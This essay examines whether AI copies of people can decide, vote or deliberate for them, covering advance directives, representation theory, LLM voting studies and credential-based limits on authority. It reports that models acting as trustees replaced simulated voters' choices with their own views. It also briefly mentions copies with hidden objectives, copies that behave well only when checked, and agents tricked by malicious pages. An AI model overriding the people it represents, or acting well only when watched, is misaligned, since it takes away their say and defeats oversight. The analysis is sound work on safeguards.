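The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She liked peanut butter sandwiches, painted much the same picture repeatedly, and seemed to enjoy her mystery novels although she probably couldn't follow the plots. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

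Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well. Before her dementia, Margo may have thought that years of it would spoil the life she had tried to lead. She can no longer form a view about her whole life, so in Dworkin's opinion she has not changed her mind, and her earlier decision still stands.

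The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 reply. People who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise what they signed. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposed about the overall shape of their lives. If few psychological connections remain between the two Margos, it is unclear why the earlier one should be able to condemn the later one to death. Dresser thought that even if they are the same person, the state has good reason to protect a patient who is enjoying her life.

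The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later took a position between them, arguing that many people with moderate dementia can still value things, not merely want them, even if they can no longer keep track of their life story. A patient who is proud of helping with medical research still has a view about what is worth doing. If Jaworska is right, doctors need to find out what the patient values now before they make a decision based on the earlier document.

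A more accurate copy wouldn't resolve this dispute. A copy trained on the emails Margo wrote at 50 would refuse the antibiotics, while one trained on recordings of her after the illness had changed her might accept them. Each could perfectly match Margo as she was at that time, and her doctors would still have to decide which one to follow. The same problem could arise without any illness for someone who appoints a copy of herself to act for decades, because people's values change.

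Medical decisions for children may involve the views of an adult who does not exist yet. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a 12-year-old, Hannah, who refuses a heart transplant that she needs to survive, and ask whether it would help to predict what she will think when she is older. They conclude that such a prediction couldn't support substituted judgment as it does for adults, though it might help to show what is in her best interests. Their example is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a transplant, later changed her mind and said at 18 that she was glad she had. But her opinion at 18 depended on the decision itself, because she would probably not have lived to that age if she had kept refusing.

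## Can a copy represent a person in votes and deliberation?

A hospital turns to a surrogate when a patient can't take part in a decision. Citizens and committee members usually could take part, but they aren't always available, and there are too many decisions for anyone to follow. Societies have long dealt with this by letting some people represent others. If closely resembling a person were enough to represent her, every citizen could have an AI copy as her own representative.

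### Being like someone and acting for her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation" in 1967. In descriptive representation, a representative resembles the people she represents, for instance by sharing their background or interests. Formal representation has two parts: authorization, the process that gives her the power to act for them, and accountability, their ability to punish or replace her if she uses it badly. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, and substantive representation means acting in their interests.

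Suppose Nora voted against her town councilor and disagrees with him about nearly everything. He still represents her, and the council's decisions bind her. Her neighbor agrees with her on every local question but has no seat. A copy that matched Nora perfectly would be in the neighbor's position. Its likeness might help it act in her interests, but nobody would have given it a seat, and likeness alone would give her no way to remove it. Pitkin held that descriptive representation, which rests on likeness, leaves "no room for representation as accountability", since people hold a representative to account for what he does rather than what he is like.

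The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers the best reply in favor of likeness. Voters can choose almost anyone and then watch that person closely, or they can choose someone who already wants what they want and will pursue it without being watched. A faithful copy looks ideal for the second approach, although it may give Nora's answers without wanting what she wants. Likeness is also a reason to select a representative, so somebody still has to make the selection. Mansbridge also expects representatives to explain their decisions and check that they and the voters still agree, with some sanctions in reserve.

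An audience can also treat someone as a representative even though nobody chose them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such people informal representatives, and they may not know they have the role. Salkin writes about people who speak for groups, but Uber's "Dara AI" had a similar role before Khosrowshahi knew of it. On Salkin's account, being treated this way gives a person influence but not authorization. A good copy of Nora could therefore sway a council without having any right to vote in it.

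### Delegates and trustees

An authorized representative still has to decide whether to follow the voters' opinions, as a delegate does, or his own judgment, as a trustee does. Writers usually associate the delegate view with James Madison, who described representative government as "the delegation of the government" to a few elected citizens. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, answering a colleague who wanted voters' instructions to bind members of Parliament. Burke told the voters that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you" if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion. Pitkin (1967) explains in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke thought of interests as objective. If they are, a member who studies the voters' interests might understand those interests better than the voters do.

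A copy trained to give Nora's answers is a delegate. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when the same language models act as trustees instead. They had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 American voters. Four models then voted on each voter's behalf on contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination.

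As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores for each option as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the trustee chose the option with the higher total. The number α sets how much the future counts. Suppose a tax would hurt a voter at first and help her later, so that yes scores 40 in the first period and 70 in the other five, while no scores 60 throughout. If α is 1, yes wins by 390 to 360. If α is 0.2, no wins by about 75 to 57. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.)

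They also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On the contested policies, trustees that gave the long term the most weight moved toward that view. GPT-4o's votes agreed with it 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was very uneven:

| Invented voters | Agreement with the model's own view, as delegate | As trustee |
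|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trusteeship also had a benefit on issues where experts agreed. Three of the four models moved closer to the experts' position, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The smallest OpenAI model moved slightly further away, mainly because its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

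Since the voters were fictional, Fulay and colleagues could not check whether the delegates voted as real people would or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. The models are also old. But the experiment shows why fidelity can't justify an AI trustee. When the trustee departs from what a Republican voter would choose, it replaces her judgment with the model's, and the model's ability to imitate her gives her no reason to accept that. Bristol's voters, by contrast, elected Burke and could replace him.

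### A voice for people who are absent

The best case for copies is that they could give most people more say in a democracy than they have now. A voter chooses between candidates who each offer a bundle of policies, and she may like one candidate's tax plan and the other's school policy. Giving her view on every policy separately would take far too much of her time. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explores whether a copy could do it for her.

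In a study based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Researchers fine-tuned six language models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models generally did better than assuming that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. Beating that assumption is a modest achievement, but voting for a candidate's whole program is roughly the choice an election gives people. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of voters also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

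The law would keep copies from deciding votes in public elections, but a committee or a neighborhood budget meeting could perhaps set its own rules. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated a group of 20 making 50 consecutive decisions. Fourteen members had broadly similar tastes, and six formed a minority. Under simple majority voting, the six could lose almost every time, so "perpetual voting" rules give more weight to members who have often lost. Absences distort these rules. For example, one rule raises everyone's weight each round, then lowers it for those who approved the winning option. Members who are absent gain weight without losing any, so they return with too much influence.

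The researchers gave each absent member an artificial delegate. It learned from her past votes how much she cared about features such as cost, and approved any option whose weighted score passed her usual threshold. Each delegate voted on behalf of only one person, so nobody could collect other people's votes. With delegates, the longest losing streaks and the inequality of influence stayed fairly close to full-attendance levels until members were absent more than half the time. Beyond that point, the delegates had too few real votes to learn from.

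This result probably overstates how well the delegates work, because the simulated members voted by the same kind of rule the delegates tried to infer: a weighted score and a threshold, with a little random noise. The members' preferences also never changed, and they never talked to each other. Even so, an absent member with an imperfect delegate may well have a fairer share of influence than one whose absence counts as approving nothing.

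### What happened on Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives deliberate for real people. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges it has enough information about her views, and posts an opinion for her. It can also propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting method that compares them in pairs picks the winner. The deliberation can proceed without the user's knowledge, though she can change or withdraw what her agent wrote. By the time of the study, 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

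The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions in one discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical) when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and nobody compared the opinions with what users would have written. Still, the pattern fits the pull toward the model's default answer that Peng and colleagues found in survey copies.

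Low and colleagues then compared Habermolt's method of reaching a group statement with nine others, on ten discussions. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the participants and how useful it would be to someone drafting a policy. Habermolt's statements were rated the most representative, but they were vague and scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness. A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how representative its statements were. One preferred them to a plain summary in 26% of its clear verdicts and the other in 87%, and only the users could have settled which judge was right.

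Habermolt's users could hold their agents to account, but they rarely did. Of 91 people whose agents had posted an opinion on the site, eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When a user corrects her agent's notes, its future opinions change, but the mistaken ones it has already posted stay up until she finds and fixes each of them, which takes more work the more the agent has done for her. The site also can't distinguish correcting a mistake from a change of mind. Users did authorize their agents, but the power to correct them provides weak accountability when so few people use it.

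### Would people rather speak for themselves?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to compare having a representative with taking part directly. Each participant helped divide three AI safety budgets among four priorities each. The priorities for privacy, for example, included ownership of personal data and limits on government surveillance. For one budget, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. For another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for her in the same kind of discussion. For the third, a single AI interviewed her, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone.

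Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI decided. They considered the first two about equally fair. Participants generally agreed that their agents represented them accurately, but 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. The researchers did not measure trust directly.

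Differences in how accurate people thought their agents were explained almost none of the gap between speaking and having a representative. Something other than fidelity seems to have been missing. One participant wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had let others steamroll it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe a similar preference in experiments where groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups did better when members acted through software agents, yet most participants said afterward that they would rather play themselves. (Those agents were not copies, and the gains were unequal, which may have put people off.)

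Accurate representatives may also give people unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four other models. Two citizens with equally faithful representatives could therefore have very different influence because one representative ran on a better model or was prompted to be pushier. An ordinary ballot avoids this problem by counting each vote once.

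### What people tell their own representatives

A representative can also misrepresent someone because she has told it too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each brief an AI representative. On average, a representative asks for

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is what the person wants, μ is what the model assumes people want, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as she tells it more. The group then adopts the average of the two requests. Since a full briefing would take unlimited effort, nobody in the model gives one.

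Suppose Nora wants to spend 90% of a fund on roads, her friend Sam wants 70%, and the model assumes 50%. If Nora says enough to make λ equal to 0.75, her representative asks for 80%. If Sam says nothing, his representative asks for 50%. The result is 65%, which is closer to Sam's wish than the 80% they would have reached by stating their views in person. People on the same side of the model's assumption can thus rely on each other to brief their representatives. If Sam wanted 10%, Nora's briefing would move the decision further from what he wants, and he would have a reason to tell his representative more. Chen and colleagues find that people on opposite sides of the assumption reveal more than people on the same side.

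In their model, people can withhold information but not lie, even though averaging rewards lying. If Nora wants 70% and the other representative asks for 30%, an honest request gets her 50%, but claiming to want 100% gets her 65%. In the simulations by Anthis and colleagues, agents that exaggerated their numbers had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but less than agents that gave true ones. A group that discusses requests may therefore resist exaggeration better than a formula does. Either way, a copy built from what Nora chooses to tell it may faithfully reproduce a position she doesn't hold.

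### Changing one's mind

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object to handing deliberation to machines at all. People who deliberate learn facts, hear concerns they had not considered and often change their views. They also have to justify themselves to each other, which can make the losing side more willing to accept the result. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people get these benefits only by taking part, so AI should translate, summarize and help them express their views, but not decide for them.

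Suppose Nora's town wants to replace some parking spaces with a bus lane, and Nora is against it because she thinks the shops will lose customers. At the meeting, a shopkeeper from the next town says that she once opposed a bus lane too, but her sales rose after it opened. Nora might change her mind, or she might doubt that the two streets are comparable. Her copy can't reliably vote as she would after the meeting unless it can predict how she would respond to an argument and a speaker she has never heard. Even a high score on survey questions would be weak evidence that the copy can do this, because surveys mostly measure opinions that people already hold.

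A copy that sticks to Nora's old opinion is open to Burke's objection to binding instructions, that "the determination precedes the discussion". But a copy that can change its mind may respond to whatever persuades the underlying model. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own leanings during debates. Researchers could test for this by putting people and their copies through the same discussion separately and comparing how far, and in which direction, each one's views shift.

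Even if the copy correctly predicted that the shopkeeper would persuade Nora, she would come home still opposed to the bus lane and find that her vote had helped approve it. She might agree once the copy explained its reasons, but the town would already have counted her as having changed her mind when she had not.

People can still change their minds when a representative speaks for them. In the budget study, participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. Some of that movement may have come from the interview, or from people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Low and colleagues add that a Habermolt user may change her views after reading what the agents agreed on, though it would be hard to tell whether the reading caused the change.

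The objection is strongest when a copy replaces someone who would otherwise have come to the meeting. If Nora works nights and couldn't have come, she doesn't miss any conversation because of her copy, and it may raise a concern about the shops that nobody else would have mentioned. If the town kept the ballot open until morning, the copy could also bring the shopkeeper's figures back to Nora and let her cast the vote herself.

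## What would justify giving a copy limited authority?

Nora may still want her copy to make some decisions without her. Suppose she owns an online furniture shop and handles 2,000 requests a year for refunds of up to $100. Each request takes her about three minutes, which she values at $3. Her copy answers these requests much as she does. She can authorize it to pay the refunds because the money is hers, but its likeness to her doesn't entitle it to pay anyone without her permission.

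### What a grant needs besides fidelity

Before Nora authorizes the copy, she should know how the vendor built it, how often its answers have differed from hers, and which kinds of request nobody has tested it on. She should also be able to withdraw her authorization at any time, for any reason, without the copy's cooperation.

Nora should write down what the copy may do. For example, she might let it approve refunds of up to $100 on orders from her shop, and no more than $2,000 a day in total, until the end of the year. Customers should know they are dealing with a copy and what it can approve. This also helps protect Nora if the copy promises a customer something it has no authority to give.

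The copy's software should record each request, the answer, the information behind it and the version of the model. If Nora later finds that the copy misread one type of receipt, she can use the records to find the other customers it affected. A person or company must also answer for what the copy does, because the copy can't pay for its mistakes. Here that would be Nora, though she might persuade the vendor to share the cost. A customer the copy refuses should be able to ask Nora to decide instead.

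Most of these terms would also suit a new employee. But if the copy is to keep working after Nora loses the capacity to switch it off, someone else must have that power. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses copies that keep relatives company by imitating a person as she was before an illness such as dementia. It recommends restricting their use if the person never consented and has no valid surrogate, and reviewing consent periodically. Someone whose copy spends her money would need at least as much protection.

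### The minimally viable permissibility principle

In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test for digital duplicates, the "minimally viable permissibility principle". They wanted conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. They hold that it is permissible to create and use a duplicate if all five of these conditions are met:

- The original gives informed consent. She knows who is copying her and why, can try the copy before other people do, and can withdraw her consent later. A planned change to the copy or its use requires fresh consent.
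- The copy does at least a little good, of a kind that other people could recognize. Amusing its owner is enough, but enriching a fraudster is not.
- People who deal with the copy know what it is. A patient may take bad news more seriously if he thinks it comes from his real doctor.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks. By default this is whoever has most control over the copy's effects, but it may be whoever profits from the copy or can best afford the precautions.
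- The situation does not call for the person herself. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who is too busy to talk to his spouse in the evenings and leaves a copy to do it.

They suspect that the fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Giving the copy authority makes this problem worse, since Nora could delete the copy on her own computer while another instance kept approving refunds elsewhere.

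The principle covers whether someone may make and use a copy, but not whether the copy's decisions bind anyone. Danaher and Nyholm think the language model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings met all five conditions. Dennett had agreed to the experiment, and the researchers were open about it. But he hadn't given the model power to sign his contracts, and meeting the conditions didn't give it that power. The conditions also require consent only from the person being copied. If Allaire agreed to a copy that approved Circle's budgets, he would satisfy the first condition even if Circle's board didn't know about the plan.

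In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) object that the principle leaves out who owns the data, what technical safeguards a copy needs and how anyone could enforce the conditions. They would give people a legal right to control the data behind their copies and to benefit from its value. (Jurcys co-founded a company that sells personal data technology.) Such a right might help Nora force a vendor to delete her emails, but a customer would still need to know whether the copy could approve his refund.

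A larger group began working towards an international consensus at a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. The resulting paper, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), has 23 authors, including Nyholm, Jurcys and several advocates of copying patients. Its framework has two tiers. The first is a weighing of harm and proportionality, and the second supports it with four values: permission to use a person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment.

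Danaher and Nyholm apply the same five conditions in every context, while Hurshman and colleagues treat copies as tools for particular contexts and adjust the balance for each one. The disagreement is milder than it looks because Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that all their conditions are necessary, and they allow that a use can meet them to different degrees. The consensus paper's abstract lists medical decision-making among the proposed uses but doesn't mention who could empower a copy to decide or who would be liable. Still, its advice to judge copies context by context suggests that Nora should grant authority for one type of decision at a time.

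### Which decisions are worth the risk?

She could choose those types with a simple rule. She should let the copy make a type of decision only if

b > u × L

where b is the benefit per decision, u is the upper bound on the copy's error rate, and L is the average loss per error, including losses to other people. An error here is an answer that differs from Nora's. If the copy has matched her on 300 requests of each type, the rule of three puts u at 1%.

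| | Refund | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per decision | $3 | $500 |
| Loss per error | $100 | $2,000,000 |
| 1% of that loss | $1 | $20,000 |
| Worth granting? | Yes | No |

The same rule can be used to calculate how many tests a decision needs. After n perfect tests, u is about 3/n, so n must be greater than 3L/b. That comes to 100 tests for refunds and 12,000 for contracts. If Nora signs five contracts a year, she would need 2,400 years to collect 12,000.

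It would be easier to reduce the loss by making decisions reversible. Suppose each contract lets Nora cancel within a week, and canceling costs her $1,000. If she catches a share r of the copy's errors in time, the average loss per error becomes

(1 − r) × $2,000,000 + r × $1,000

| Share of errors she catches | Average loss per error | 1% of that loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
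| 90% | $200,900 | $2,009 |
| 99% | $20,990 | $210 |

Catching 90% of the errors isn't enough, because the expected loss is still four times the $500 benefit. Catching 99% is enough, but only if checking the contracts costs little. If Nora spends $300 worth of her time on each contract, the benefit falls to $200, which no longer exceeds the expected loss. The supplier also has to agree to the cancellation clause, and some acts have no equivalent safeguard. For example, Nora can't take back a customer's medical details once the copy has emailed them to a stranger.

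The least reliable number in the rule is u, especially when L is large. Tests include few large decisions, so the bound for them is much looser than 1%. Swindlers would also focus on these decisions, and a copy with a hidden objective would have the most reason to wait for them. Misjudging u also matters more when L is large. If the true error rate were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss on a refund would rise from $1 to $2, still less than the benefit, but the expected loss on a contract would rise by $20,000.

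The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to a loss that Nora could suffer only once. If her shop is worth $500,000, a $2 million mistake would ruin her, even if the rule's estimate was a profit over a thousand contracts. A hard limit protects her better because it doesn't depend on u. A $2,000 daily cap on refunds limits her refund losses to that amount each day, even if a fraudster finds a message that fools the copy every time.

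### Tests that go beyond agreement

Nora could also learn more from each test by changing a single morally relevant fact and checking whether the copy's answer changes when hers does. Suppose she and the copy both approved 100 requests for damaged chairs. She rewrites each one so that the customer admits to having stood on the chair, and she would now refuse 30 of them. A copy that ignored this fact would approve all 200 requests. It would match her on 170 of them, or 85%, but disagree with her in all 30 cases where the fact changed her answer.

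Nora should also change irrelevant facts, such as the customer's surname, to check that the answer stays the same. These tests can show that the copy responds to a given fact as she does. They can't cover facts that nobody thought to change, and changing facts one at a time misses the effects of combinations. For example, Nora might forgive a late request if the chair arrived broken but not if the customer just dislikes the color.

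Another test is to have Nora and the copy decide the same requests, without letting her see the copy's answers. If she saw them first, she might accept a reasonable answer that she wouldn't have given herself, which would inflate the agreement rate. She should continue the test after she grants the authority, because customers may then start to write different requests. A program could hold payments for a day and send her a random 10% of the requests.

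If the program makes its choice only after the copy has answered, the copy can't tell from a request whether Nora will check it, so it can't choose to behave well only on the ones she checks. But if the copy got 1% of the 2,000 refunds wrong, it would make 20 errors a year, and Nora would see only about two of them. She would also learn very little about how it handles contracts, because there are so few to sample.

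A copy can also refer difficult requests to Nora, and she can measure how well it picks them. Suppose it would get 50 of 1,000 requests wrong if it answered them all. It can refer 200 to her, and it chooses 45 of those 50 along with 155 it would have got right. It then makes five errors in the remaining 800 decisions, or about 0.6%. If it had chosen the 200 at random, it would have made about 40 errors, or 5%.

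The rule above also determines when the copy should defer to Nora. For a refund that saves $3 and risks $100, it should pass her the request if its chance of being wrong is above 3%. This works only if the copy can estimate that chance, and the most dangerous errors are those it makes with full confidence. The expense manager's copy, for example, would probably have been fully confident in its response to the stranger's request. Nora should therefore also require the copy to defer in cases that don't depend on its judgment, such as a new bank account or a third request from the same customer.

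The last option is to examine the network itself. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks solve a task by the same method, without working out what the method is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its answers. Then they compare the networks' representations, the patterns of internal activity that an input produces. If the two networks use the same method, each network's representations should be about as similar to those of the other's variants as to those of its own.

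They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list first, and others counted. All were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished them. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sorting networks had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs of one sorting network and one counting network. The test also separated two families of small language models that complete the same kind of sentence by different methods.

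Nora can't use this to compare the copy with herself, because it requires access to the internals of both systems. She might someday use it to check whether an updated copy still works like the one she tested, but a vendor may not be able to give her the access she would need. So far, Sun and Toneva have applied it to simple tasks and to models far smaller than those behind current copies.

### Credentials for a copy

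Once Nora has chosen the copy's powers, she could list the limits in its prompt, but they would hold only as long as the copy followed the prompt. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) compares two ways to let an AI agent buy a plane ticket. The user can give it her card number and tell it her budget, or a booking service can keep the card and enforce a spending limit. With the second method, the agent can't overspend even if a malicious web page tricks it.

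South and colleagues propose a "delegation credential", a digital record that the user signs cryptographically so that others can check that she issued it and that nobody has altered it. A service that receives the credential can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether she has permitted the action. Nora's credential would identify the copy as a copy, name her as the person it acts for, and list the $100 and $2,000 limits and the expiry date.

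The credential doesn't depend on how well the copy imitates Nora, so an ordinary refund program could hold the same one. A copy that a stranger built from her podcast could sound exactly like her but still couldn't get money from a payment service that required the credential. The copy should also have its own login. If it used her password, the records wouldn't show which of them had approved a refund. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly recommends that AI agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

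Many apps use a standard called OAuth, for example when someone lets a travel app read her calendar. Its permissions are often not specific enough for a copy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary permission to read files does not specify the purpose, who may receive the contents, how many times the agent may use the permission, or that the permission ends with the task. Newer systems are more specific. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, and the system returns a receipt.

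*Provable Authority* also proposes checking AI agents against the same record of powers an organization keeps for its human staff. Before a payment, the system would reserve the amount against limits on single and total spending, then issue a single-use credential. At Circle, a request from Allaire's copy would then succeed or fail according to the company's record, however much the copy sounded like him. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a form of delegation that is valid only if several principals approve it, so Circle could require both Allaire's approval and the board's.

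A copy's knowledge of its original should not extend these powers. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that may help an agent decide from a source that can authorize it to act. Nora's emails may show that she has always given one loyal customer a full refund, even on expensive tables. The copy can use this when it decides on his $80 request. If he asks for $400, the emails give the copy good reason to expect her to say yes, but it still has to ask her.

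Credentials make it easier to withdraw authority, because Nora can cancel one without finding and deleting every instance of the copy. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delayed action can take place after its approval has ended, so the payment service should check the credential when it pays, not just when the copy sends the request. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would also make authority depend on whether the evidence for trusting the system still applies. For example, if the vendor replaced the copy's underlying model, Nora's 300 tests would apply to a system she no longer used, and the copy's powers could lapse until she had tested the new one.

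According to *AI Identity* (2026), when one AI agent passes a task to a second and the second passes it to a third, no standard ready for general use lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person. Nora could avoid this problem by forbidding the copy to delegate. Even a perfect credential would prove only that she granted the authority, so the copy could still make bad decisions within its limits.

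### Would such a limited copy be useful?

A copy with this many restrictions could still save Nora work, because she doesn't have to approve each refund. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which users set reusable rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask first. In one, the software consults the user only about requests that her rules haven't already approved.

Small decisions can also take up most of the time. Each year Nora spends $6,000 worth of her time on refunds and $2,500 worth on five contracts, so a copy that handled only refunds would save about 70% of the total. At an error rate of 1%, its mistakes would cost her $2,000 a year, and checking 10% of the refunds herself would take $600 worth of her time. She would still gain $3,400. Letting the copy sign the contracts would save another $2,500 but could add $100,000 a year in expected losses. It could still read the contracts and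 mark the clauses she usually rejects, since that gives it no power to bind her.

The objection is stronger for people who want a copy to act for them when their judgment matters most. An executive may want her copy to respond to a takeover bid while she is in surgery, and a copy limited to routine approvals can't do that. Her company would do better to appoint a human deputy in advance, who could ask the copy what she would probably think.

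Nora may not even need a copy to handle refunds. If she approves nearly every request that arrives within 30 days with a receipt, a short program could apply that rule, and she could read every line of it. The copy is worth the extra risk only if it handles exceptions better, such as a request from a loyal customer who lost his receipt while moving house. She can find out by running both on the same requests and comparing how often each departs from her own decisions and how much those departures cost.
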